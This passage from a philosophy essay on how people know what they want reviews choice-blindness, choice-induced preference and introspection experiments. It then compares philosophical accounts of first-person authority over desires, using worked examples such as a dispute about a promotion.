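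Researchers can detect the problem by having some participants rate the items twice *before* they choose. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any spread they show must have some other cause. Chen and Risen found a spread in such participants. Researchers can therefore attribute to choosing only the spread that exceeds this comparison group's. When Chen and Risen controlled for the problem, they found little or no sign that choosing had changed preferences.

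Other researchers then ran corrected versions of the experiment. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in all. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which psychologists usually regard as small to medium, and no evidence that unpublished null results explained the effect.

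So choosing does seem to change preferences, which supports the weakest part of Baker's argument. The participants stuck to their choices and also rated the things they had chosen as more desirable. If someone torn between two posters says "I want this one" and takes it, her statement may well be truer a few minutes later than when she said it.

But the participants made a choice, whereas Baker's claim is about what happens when a person forms a belief. Dissonance theory would explain the effect by what a participant gave up, not by what she believed about herself. A better test of his view would have some people judge which item they wanted more without choosing one, and check whether their ratings still moved apart. Ratings are also reports, and a participant might raise hers to seem consistent without wanting the item any more than before. This worry is more serious in experiments where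 researchers secretly swap what people chose. And a modest average shift between two things someone already likes about equally gives no reason to think the gambler could lose his desire to play by announcing that he has lost it.

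## How accurate are people about their own preferences in experiments?

Someone who picks out a poster in a shop could know four separate things: that she wants it, what made her choose it, which poster she chose, and whether she will enjoy having it on her wall. She could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. She may want the poster but say she chose it for its colours, when she actually chose it because it was hanging at eye level. A week later she may not remember which of two similar posters she took, and a month later she may be sick of it. None of this would show that she didn't know what she wanted in the shop.

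Byrne, Lawlor and the other philosophers mostly try to explain how a person knows that she wants something. The experiments that people usually cite against self-knowledge instead test whether she knows what made her choose something, or whether she remembers what she chose.

### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their view, someone who explains why she chose a thing relies on a theory, often learned from those around her, about what usually leads people to choose such things. Her explanation is right when the theory happens to fit her case.

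Nisbett and Wilson disguised their best-known experiment as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have a habit of looking along a row before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

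The experiment tests whether people know what influenced their choice. A shopper who pointed to the right-hand pair knew which pair she had chosen, but the interviewers didn't ask whether she wanted it. We also can't tell whether position influenced her in particular, since about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked that pair even if position had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some participants may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

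*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This seems right in the case of the stockings, since a shopper could be fully aware of comparing the pairs and choosing one without being aware of what caused her to choose it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that a person knows more than observers do about her own emotions, evaluations and plans.

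Some of the research Nisbett and Wilson review comes closer to the question of what people want. In one experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise. Yet they reported no less fear of snakes. Nisbett and Wilson infer that the participants' motives had changed but that they couldn't report the change. But perhaps the participants were still as frightened and were only more willing to approach the snake, in which case their reports about their fear were true.

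In another study, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. They could say what they thought now but were wrong about what they used to think. A psychologist who compared only the two statements could easily mistake this error for ignorance of their present opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson's main argument is that outsiders give the same explanations as the people who made the choice. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows varied five details of a job application, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women who read the application judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details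 would affect their own judgements.

The researchers measured accuracy by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For judgements of intelligence, both groups were almost exactly right, with correlations of 0.94 for the women and 0.98 for the outsiders. For the other three judgements, the women's reports bore almost no relation to the real effects (between −0.31 and 0.14), and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that researchers should count someone as aware of an influence only if she reports it more accurately than an outsider could.

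This is a good rule, but the experiment could apply it only to averages. Each woman read just one version of the application, so nobody could compare her report with the coffee's effect on her. Outsiders might correctly guess how much spilled coffee bothers people on average without knowing which women it bothered. A fair test of self-knowledge would have to measure separately what influences each person.

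### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but complain that nobody was continuing its work. They continued it using a card trick that can reveal individual people's mistakes.

In their first experiment, from 2005, Johansson and Hall showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per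 cent when the count included those they reported after the experiment. When they didn't notice a swap, participants explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said that he liked earrings, but only the woman he had rejected was wearing them. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness".

The swaps test whether people keep track of what they chose. They also provide stronger evidence than the stockings about people's explanations, since the earrings can't have been the man's reason for choosing a woman who wasn't wearing any. But he was holding a photograph that he took to be his choice, and he answered by looking at it. The trick doesn't show whether people holding the photograph they really chose do the same or remember why they chose it.

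Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) later tested whether a swap also changes what people prefer. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 40 people chose between faces in the same way, rated them, and then chose again from the same pairs with no swaps. Participants chose the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6 per cent of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so they more often chose the face they had originally rejected. They also rated the rejected faces higher at the end of the experiment, when they saw each face by itself.

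Some of the difference between noticed and unnoticed swaps probably arises because people with a clear preference are more likely to notice. But this can't explain the overall drop, because the 56.6 per cent figure includes every swap.

People may also come to like a face just because they have looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers openly handed some participants the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These participants stuck to their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for participants the researchers had tricked in a similar experiment. Looking at the face for longer therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and it matters that people believe they chose it.

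This result bears on Baker's claim that judging that one wants something more can make it true. Unlike people in the free-choice experiments, these participants believed they had chosen the face when they hadn't. In Baker's terms, "I preferred her" began as a false belief and became partly true. But the participants had also just thought of reasons for liking the face, which might have changed their minds whatever they believed about their earlier choice.

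### Noticing without saying so

All this assumes that people who said nothing about a swap hadn't noticed it. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested that assumption in two experiments with 64 participants. Everyone made 30 choices on a computer, and on eight of them the screen then showed the picture they had rejected. Participants had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice. Meanwhile, a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

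In one experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs, and the pictures were sometimes swapped so that they saw the one they had rejected as their choice. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps as they happened, but later identified 84 per cent. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps that they had clearly said nothing about at the time. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them explained afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that" when the first wrong pictures appeared, and then calmly gave reasons for choosing them.

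The researchers asked these participants which photograph had scored higher in a competition, not which one they liked more. So although the participants knew what they had chosen, the experiment doesn't test whether they knew what they preferred.

The other 23 participants judged the attractiveness of women's faces, as in the original research. They reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had said nothing about. This looks much better for choice blindness. However, they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps that they *had* reported, so they had clearly forgotten many swaps that they noticed. A rough correction is possible. Participants picked out 53 per cent of the swaps they had reported, and wrongly picked out about 9 per cent of the pairs that were never swapped. Suppose that they remembered the swaps they noticed silently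 as well as the ones they reported, and that they picked out the swaps they missed only as often as unswapped pairs. If *n* is the share of the 68 unreported swaps that they noticed, then:

> 0.53*n* + 0.09(1 − *n*) = 20/68 = 0.29
>
> *n* = 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45 per cent

So participants may have noticed nearly half of the swaps they didn't mention. The true figure could well be higher, because people probably remember a swap better if they complained about it.

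In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't report the swap at the time. This is weaker evidence of awareness than what people said afterwards, because a person's eyes might react to something she isn't aware of. Johansson and Hall's group had also found wider pupils after unreported swaps in an earlier study, and took them as a sign of mental effort, not awareness. Some of the groups are also very small. In the experiment with colour photographs, the pupil data for swaps that people mentioned neither at the time nor afterwards came from only 16 trials, spread across 11 people. Their pupils were not reliably wider than usual in those trials, but so few trials can't rule out a difference.

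Johansson and colleagues had already considered whether participants were noticing the swaps and keeping quiet about them. They thought it unlikely, partly because people speak with as much confidence and feeling about a swapped photograph as about one they chose. But someone who notices the swap and assumes it is part of the task might well speak normally about the photograph.

People may also keep quiet because they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, a fake Windows error interrupted a computerised version of the face experiment, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. With some participants he seemed to know what he was doing, and with others he admitted that he didn't. On the next swap, 44 per cent of the people who had met the incompetent researcher clicked "I chose the other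 card", compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one. Four trials later, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Marchant and colleagues found similar short-lived effects in two further experiments. In one, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticized the laboratory. In the other, 442 people read an online welcome message that made the researchers sound experienced or inexperienced. In both, people who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that hadn't happened, so they may have become more willing to blame the experimenter as well as better at noticing real swaps.

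The original 13 per cent therefore includes only the swaps people complained about, and nobody knows how many they missed. Some people probably did miss them. Grassi and colleagues' participants were looking at a screen, where a wrong picture could be a computer error, but someone who has just watched an experimenter hand over a card has good reason to doubt her own memory. How much people care also matters. Grassi and colleagues note that other researchers found children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

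### A hundred homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured separately for each person what influenced their choices. In the study, 723 people made choices and another 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each chooser made 100 choices, either between imaginary homes to rent or between real films. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. The researchers told the choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Those who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose.

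Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices. A weight is a number that represents how much an attribute counts. In the simplest model, a person multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the option with the higher total.

Suppose that someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9:

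> Home A = (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.2) = 0.415
>
> Home B = (0.75 × 0.3) + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.405

She narrowly prefers A. If her weight for kitchens were 0.40, the totals would be 0.455 and 0.585, and she would prefer B. The researchers could therefore infer a little about her weights from one choice and a good deal from a hundred. They also allowed for people who simplify, for example by considering only one attribute or by giving equal weight to all the attributes they care about. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full method.

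For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine they had inferred from her choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80, and the senior professors were the most pessimistic.

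These averages need correcting because about half of the people choosing homes, and 15 per cent of those choosing films, seem to have considered only one attribute. Someone who always takes the bigger home can get a perfect correlation just by saying that she cared only about size. When Morris and colleagues left these people out, the averages fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The results also hardly changed when the researchers dropped every attribute to which a person had given a weight near zero, which suggests that people knew how much the other attributes mattered to them, and not just which ones they had ignored.

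People were less accurate about what method they had used. Between a third and a half correctly said which of three shortcuts they had and hadn't taken, compared with about one in six who would have been right by guessing.

People might have reported their weights accurately by remembering what they chose, rather than by looking into their own minds, so high correlations alone don't settle how they knew. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each observer all the choices one person had made, and paid observers more for estimating that person's weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, with average correlations of roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers did better, at 0.80 and 0.57, even though nobody had paid them to be accurate. They therefore pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

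A chooser might still have been more accurate than observers because she knew herself in some other way, such as already knowing that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the chooser's. Nisbett and Wilson suggested checking more directly by asking people for their weights *before* they see the options. If people did equally well in advance, they wouldn't need access to the process of choosing. But they would still have some self-knowledge of desire, because someone who can say in advance that she cares more about space than about kitchens knows something about what she wants.

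The findings from Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and Morris and colleagues' choosers are compatible. The choosers were thinking about size and kitchens, which were listed in the table, whereas none of the shoppers were thinking about where the stockings lay. People may know quite well how much they care about the things they are considering without knowing that something else is affecting them. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues, which are known to influence such choices. It would also be worth testing choices made without a table, since people don't get one when choosing a real home.

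*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* is the most direct test of whether people know what they want. In five experiments with almost 2,200 participants, the researchers asked people how much they wanted various outcomes and compared the answers with the preferences their choices revealed. The answers correlated strongly with those preferences, and participants judged their own preferences more accurately than observers did. When the researchers changed participants' preferences about how others should fare, the participants' reports changed to match.

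People were less accurate when the answer might embarrass them. Those whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misstate how much they wanted to benefit others. They may have been deceiving themselves, or have known the truth and not wanted to say it.

### Predicting what one will enjoy

Marcus holds that someone knows what she wants only if it gives her the pleasure she expected. If he is right, experiments that test how well people predict their enjoyment also test how well they know their desires. Most other philosophers would say that a person can know she wants something and still be wrong about how much she will like it.

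In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, an essay with the same title as the 1977 article, Nisbett (2006) warns readers not to be too sure that they know what makes them happy. He argues that people are unreliable about why they behave as they do or like what they like, which is not quite the same as being unreliable about what they will like.

One experiment in the 1977 article does involve a prediction. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. When shown the passage afterward, they predicted that it would have made the scene more moving. But students who read the scene with the passage found it no more moving than those who read it without. This is a mistake about a feeling, though hardly about enjoyment, and the scene may already have been so upsetting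 that a few more sentences could add nothing.

Psychologists have since studied such predictions under the name of affective forecasting. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as the end of a relationship or a failure to get tenure. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the way researchers ask. Someone may predict how she will feel about a break-up, but researchers later ask how she feels in general, when she may be thinking about something else. If Levine and colleagues are right, people predict their feelings better than the earlier results suggested.

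Even a large error of this kind doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Suppose a diner expects 10 units of pleasure from the curry and 7 from the sushi, but would really get 6 from the curry and 4 from the sushi. She overestimates both but still orders the right dish. She would choose the wrong one only if her errors about the two dishes differed enough to reverse their ranking. Katherine is at greater risk of choosing wrongly, because she knows what one baby was like but has never lived with two children.

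How strictly Marcus means his condition therefore matters. If people had to get as much pleasure as they expected, they would seldom know what they wanted, even when they ordered dinner and enjoyed it, because they routinely expect too much. If they need only get the right sort of pleasure, the diner knows that she wants the curry, and most of the research on forecasting doesn't cast doubt on that.

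### What the accounts can take from the experiments

Choosers in Morris and colleagues' experiments did better than observers who had seen every choice. This counts against Ryle's view that people know themselves better than others do only because they have watched themselves for longer. It is less of a problem for Lawlor, Cassam and Carruthers, because they allow for evidence that no observer has, such as inner speech. A chooser may have heard herself think "too small" forty times, whereas the observer saw only which homes she picked. Researchers could test this explanation by having choosers think aloud and giving observers the recordings. If the observers then did as well as the choosers, that would suggest choosers had been interpreting the same kind of evidence.

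Carruthers also relies on people's sincere mistakes about their own minds, and this part of his case has weakened somewhat. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, not about what they wanted. The swaps seemed to provide the mistakes he needed, with people sincerely crediting themselves with a preference they never had, but some of those people knew the choice wasn't theirs and were being cooperative.

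Byrne can explain choice blindness. Someone who finds the face in the swapped photograph attractive will conclude that she prefers it, and by then she may be right. She is wrong only about what she preferred a few seconds earlier. Moran could say something similar, since asking people for their reasons invites them to make up their minds again. One of Grassi and colleagues' participants said that two pictures were similar but that the one on the screen looked more vivid, which sounds like someone reconsidering the choice. The swaps therefore can't settle whether Byrne or Moran is right.

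One of Morris and colleagues' less noticed results is more awkward for Byrne. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who did better on a test of reasoning were not reliably more accurate about their weights. If people know their desires by ordinary reasoning, one might expect good reasoners to know theirs better. A few of these participants might even be mild examples of people who reason well but are blind to their own desires, a group Byrne says doesn't seem to exist. But a correlation based on only nine attributes is a noisy measure of any one person's accuracy, and even poor reasoners may manage a step as simple as Byrne's. Before treating any participant as an example, researchers would have to check whether the same people are inaccurate about their weights when retested.

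Constitutive accounts are the hardest to test in this way. If the weights are desires, someone who reports them inaccurately seems to be a counterexample to self-intimation. Bilgrami and Coliva would reply that a tendency to pick bigger homes is a disposition, not a commitment, so they never claimed she must know about it. But then people who report their weights accurately aren't evidence for their view either.

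Any experiment of this kind is also limited because the researchers have to measure what people want by what they choose. Sinclair, who is trying to give up smoking, might turn down a cigarette a hundred times. A model of his choices would give cigarettes a negative weight, so if he truthfully said that he badly wanted one, the researchers would have to count his answer as a mistake. Katherine's answer would be even harder to check, since she can't make a hundred choices about having a second child.

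## What kind of authority does "I want this" carry?

The people choosing homes in the experiments had authority about their preferences in the sense that they were right more often than observers. But philosophers also use the word for other kinds of standing. Someone who says what she wants may have any of these four:

- She is more likely to be right than anyone else.
- She has peculiar access, a source that nobody else can use.
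- She is entitled to settle the matter, so her answer stands because she gave it.
- Other people owe it to her to believe what she says, or at least not to contradict her.

Suppose Ravi is in hospital and tells a nurse, "I want the soup." Normally he would have all four kinds of authority, but he could have any one of them without the others.

Imagine first that the patient's illness has taken away his sense of hunger, so he works out what he wants from the record of past meals that hangs on his bed. The nurses could read it too, but they don't bother, so his only authority is that he is more likely than they are to be right about what he wants. He has no authority to choose his meals, because his doctor has put him on a fixed diet. Nobody has to take his word either, because he has lied about his appetite all week to get extra puddings for a friend.

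Suppose a patient can feel hunger pangs, but a fever makes him misread them. He has evidence the nurses lack, yet a nurse who has seen hundreds of such fevers may judge his hunger better than he does. If the doctor lets him choose his meals, he has the right to decide what he eats. He keeps this right even if he can no longer feel the pangs and ticks the menu half asleep, and even if his nurse doesn't believe he wants what he ticked.

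Finally, suppose Ravi has always been honest, but he is back on the fixed diet, has no sense of hunger, and reads the record less carefully than his nurses do. It would still be wrong for a nurse to announce to the ward that he doesn't really want the soup.

Ticking the menu settles only what Ravi will eat. Moran thinks people can also settle what they *want*, by making up their minds. Parrott uses a similar idea in *Expressing First-Person Authority* to explain why listeners should trust what people say about their attitudes. He argues that the speaker is expressing her power to determine the attitude, and that nobody else has this power.

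### Speaking from a desire

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a child who has hurt himself first cries, and that adults then teach him words to use instead. On a traditional reading, "I'm in pain" is therefore no more true or false than a cry. If "I want tea" worked the same way, that would explain why nobody asks Jim for his evidence. But few philosophers accept this view, as Winokur (2021) explains in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, because people use such sentences in reasoning, as in "If I want tea and Pam wants coffee, we need two cups", which works only if "I want tea" can be true.

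Dorit Bar-On keeps the comparison with crying but avoids this problem. In *Speaking My Mind*, she argues that when people say what they feel or want, they directly express the state they are talking about. Her view, which she calls neo-expressivism, depends on Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between what a person expresses by *acting* and what a *sentence* expresses. When Jim says "I want tea", his act of speaking expresses his desire, as reaching for the cup would. But the sentence means that he wants tea, so it is true if he does and false if he doesn't. In *Neo-Expressivism*, Bar-On (2019) compares "Oh for some rain today!" with "I hope we'll get some rain today". A speaker can use either to express the same hope, but only the second names it.

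This explains why "How do you know?" sounds wrong as a reply to "I want this". Nobody asks a man reaching for a cup how he found out that he wanted it, because he isn't reporting a discovery. Pam can still wonder whether Jim is sincere. Jim can also be sincere but wrong, much as an animal can bare its teeth without being angry. The diner who orders champagne and then realises that he wants a martini may have expressed *a* desire for champagne without expressing any desire of his own.

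Critics object that this explains why listeners don't challenge Jim but not how he knows what he wants. A dog whining at the fridge also expresses a desire, and few people would credit it with self-knowledge. Bar-On replies that these are separate questions, and that neo-expressivism explains people's authority and can be combined with various accounts of what makes their statements knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also suggests her own account, in which Jim's desire is his reason for speaking and also justifies what he says, although he doesn't use it as evidence. She returns to the objection in *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright 2023), a debate with Crispin Wright.

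It is reasonable to separate the questions, and Winokur too thinks that authority doesn't depend on self-knowledge. But her suggestion about knowledge doesn't explain why Jim is entitled to say he knows what he wants, as he presumably thinks he is. The fact that his desire made him speak isn't enough to show this. Lucy Campbell, another expressivist, tries to fill this gap by defining knowledge as an ability to respond rationally to a fact. A woman who knows that she wants water can pour herself a glass, change her route to pass a drinking fountain, or say that she wants some. This makes speaking part of what it is to know, but Campbell then has to explain what makes a response rational without relying on knowledge.

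Neo-expressivism also fits some wants better than others. Winokur considers objections about lasting dispositions and about negative statements. When Ben mentions the skates he has wanted for months, his desire may not be active until someone asks. And if Jim says "I don't want tea" because he is indifferent, there is no desire for him to express.

### Doubting what someone says she wants

Casey Doyle has proposed that it takes more to reject what a person says about her own mind than what she says about someone else's. Barz quotes Doyle's two examples in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*. In the first, a friend tells you that Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost. You know that Tom isn't a baseball fan, so you can reasonably disbelieve her, even if you have no idea why she thinks so. In the second, she says that she wants a cup of coffee, and you know that she doesn't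 drink coffee. Doyle thinks you should still take her word for it unless you also have evidence for an explanation of how she went wrong, such as that she is trying to fit in, is drunk, or is deceiving herself.

Barz objects with the case of Ralph, a professor who says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent but consistently treats women as less intelligent. His colleagues can tell that what he says is false without knowing whether he is lying or deceiving himself. Doyle could require only evidence that his false statement has *some* explanation. But every mistake has an explanation, so this requirement would add nothing to the evidence that Ralph is wrong.

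Barz seems right that a doubter doesn't always need an explanation, but having one often helps. The friend's past dislike of coffee is weak evidence about what she wants today, because tastes change. Learning that she is trying to impress someone would make that evidence much stronger. Ralph's colleagues already have so much evidence that they don't need an explanation.

### What listeners owe

Talia Bettcher bases this authority on ethics instead of self-knowledge. Her *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) is mainly about trans people's authority over their own gender, but she thinks the same kind of authority extends to feelings, consent and wants. In *Gender and First-Person Authority*, Turyn describes Bettcher's argument as a dilemma for philosophers who base authority on self-knowledge. They might claim that people necessarily know their own minds well enough to justify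 deference, but wishful thinking and self-deception make this false. Or they might appeal to how accurate people actually are, but then a speaker would lose her authority whenever someone else was better informed.

For Bettcher, contradicting people about their attitudes can violate their autonomy. If Aaron notices Ben tapping his foot on a date, he may ask whether Ben wants to go home, but he shouldn't tell Ben that he does, either without asking or after Ben says no. Bettcher regards both as attempts at control. Even a true claim can be used to wrong someone, as when a man bullies his partner into confessing that she acted out of spite, and she did. But Bettcher allows that a therapist or a very close friend may sometimes correct a person about whether he really loves his sibling.

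The dilemma shows that self-knowledge can't justify deferring to people in every case. But respect can't be the only reason to take their word. Pam brings Jim tea because she believes he wants it. If his authority were only ethical, she would have a duty not to contradict him but no reason to expect him to drink it.

Bettcher's rule is about how to treat people, not what to believe about them. Turyn objects that people can follow it without believing what the speaker says. In one example, Dana uses the right pronouns for Chris, who is nonbinary, while believing that Chris is a man. Chris would have reason to feel hurt on finding out, so Turyn concludes that listeners should also believe what people say about their gender. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, points out that Turyn's reasons are moral. She thinks it is hard to demand that people believe a claim while denying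 that the speaker's word is good evidence for it, so the speaker must also be better placed than others to know. On her reading of Bettcher, a person who says she is a woman is taking on a category, not describing herself, and if she succeeds, this makes her claim true.

Wanting to stay out for the evening is different, because Ben's saying that he wants to stay doesn't make it true. Aaron also seems to do nothing wrong if he orders another drink while privately suspecting that Ben is tired. So it is clearer that listeners owe people restraint about their wants than that they owe them belief.

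*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues that even for gender, a duty never to reject what people say is too strong. It proposes that people have a right to recognition when they can defend what they say against objections. That requirement may be reasonable for claims that matter a great deal, but Ben shouldn't have to defend his wish to finish an evening out.

### Knowing one's mind and not being believed

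Cristina Borgoni argues that prejudice can take away people's authority without affecting their self-knowledge. She imagines an enslaved man who says that he wants to be free and to have a home of his own. The people around him treat this as a sign that he doesn't know his own mind. He knows what he wants as well as anyone does, but in that society he isn't an authority on it. Borgoni also describes a woman who tells a colleague which candidate she believes they should hire, and is told that she doesn't believe it and that women just like to make a fuss. Borgoni concludes that nobody has authority unless other people recognise it.

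Coliva could reply that by authority she means only that when people judge that they are in certain mental states, they are usually or always right, and that prejudice doesn't change this. Borgoni accepts this reply as fair but points out that Coliva introduces authority as the idea that it is unreasonable to doubt what people say about their own minds. She thinks philosophers often confuse being safe from error with being safe from doubt.

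This is an important distinction, but her conclusion seems too strong. She herself says that the doubts about the enslaved man are wrong, both morally and as judgements of the evidence. If so, his listeners *ought* to believe him, and he still has a right to the authority they refuse to recognise. Her example is more damaging to the view that people have authority because of rules for talking about the mind. If those rules are just what a community does, then slaveholders who always dismiss what enslaved people say about their wants aren't breaking any rule. Wright would need to explain why their practice is mistaken and not merely different.

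### The accounts compared

The table lists where authority comes from on each account, which desires the account covers, and what would count against a person's report.

| Account | Source of authority | Desires it covers | What would defeat a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | A mechanism that detects one's own desires | Any that the mechanism can detect | Signs that it has misfired |
| Byrne | Reasoning from what is desirable | Most, but not cravings one disapproves of | Signs that the person sees the merits but isn't drawn to the thing |
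| Ashwell | How valuable the thing appears | Mainly those felt now | Signs that it doesn't appeal to her |
| Fernández | A belief with the same cause as the desire | Those that come from other desires, values or urges | Signs that the cause was present but the desire wasn't |
| Shimamura | Using the ability to desire in answering | Whatever moves a person to act | Her conduct when she gets the chance |
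| Marcus | Pleasure in the prospect | Pleasure-linked desires | Disappointment on getting the thing |
| Lawlor, Cassam, Carruthers | More evidence, some of it private | Hard cases for Lawlor, nearly all for the others | A better explanation of the evidence |
| Shoemaker | Rationality and the concept of wanting | Those of a rational person | Signs of irrationality or of misunderstanding the word |
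| Wright | A default rule of belief | Any that people ordinarily avow | Conduct that makes more sense if she is wrong |
| Bilgrami, Coliva | Being committed | Commitments only | Unwillingness to answer for the commitment |
| Moran | Making up one's mind | Those that respond to reasons | Signs that the desire doesn't follow her judgement |
| Baker | A judgement that strengthens the desire | Which of two desires is stronger | Failure to act on the judgement |
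| Bar-On | Speaking directly from the desire | Those she can express now | Signs that no such desire lies behind her words |
| Bettcher | Autonomy | Any, though what she claims is restraint | Very little, except between intimates or in therapy |

### Twenty years together

Martin, an engineer, says he wants to be promoted to head of his department, but Ruth, his partner of twenty years, says he doesn't. He has let the application deadline pass twice, comes home cheerful after visiting building sites, and was miserable for the six months he filled in as head.

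On an inner-sense theory, Ruth can claim that Martin's mechanism for detecting desires has misfired. She can't observe the mechanism, so she would need to point to a pattern of conduct that would be very surprising if he really wanted the job. On Byrne's or Fernández's account, she can say that Martin values the promotion and therefore believes, wrongly, that he wants it. Her case would be stronger if he praised the salary and the status but did nothing when he had an easy opportunity to apply.

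On Ashwell's account, Ruth can instead ask Martin to describe an ordinary Tuesday as head of department. If nothing about it appeals to him, she has good reason to doubt that he wants the job, though she depends on him for the description. For Shimamura, the test is whether Martin would take the job if he could. Passing up two chances counts against his claim, unless something else, such as fear of rejection, held him back.

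Marcus's account gives her the strongest position. If Martin expects to enjoy the job, she can claim that he doesn't really want it because it would disappoint him, and his six miserable months are good evidence for this. But he might still want the promotion in the sense of intending to get it.

If the inferentialists are right, Ruth may simply have interpreted the evidence better than Martin has. Some invented numbers show how his word could lose. Suppose that she starts with even odds, and that 80 per cent of people in his position who want a promotion say so. Since his colleagues expect ambition, 40 per cent of those who don't want one say so too. Suppose also that 20 per cent of those who want it would miss both deadlines, compared with 80 per cent of those who don't, and that each piece of evidence is independent of the other:

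> Odds that he wants it = 1 × (0.80 / 0.40) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 1 to 2

The probability that Martin wants the promotion is one in three. For tea, if only 2 per cent of people who don't want it say that they do, the first fraction becomes 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. Evidence against the report as strong as that in Martin's case would still leave odds of 10 to 1 in its favour. So even if Martin knows his own mind perfectly, pressure to *say* that he is ambitious makes his statement weaker evidence.

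Ruth's evidence is also less complete than twenty years might suggest. Woollard, writing about gender, points out that even a spouse misses many parts of a person's life and sees only behaviour in the rest. Martin may spend every train journey planning how he would run the department. Ruth should ask about this before drawing her conclusion.

On Shoemaker's account, Ruth would have to show that Martin is being irrational about the job or doesn't understand what wanting is. Missed deadlines alone hardly show either. One missed deadline wouldn't overturn Wright's default, but the two missed deadlines together with the six months might. If she could also point to a father who always measured Martin by his title, she would have the kind of explanation Doyle asks for.

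Bilgrami and Coliva would treat Martin like the man who says he wants to be reconciled with his brother. Ruth can claim that Martin has a contrary disposition, but she can deny his commitment only if he shrugs off the missed deadlines or doesn't really think the promotion is worth having. Victoria McGeer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that people who say what they want commit themselves to acting accordingly. On that view, when Martin does nothing, Ruth may have grounds to complain that he hasn't kept his word, as well as to doubt what he said.

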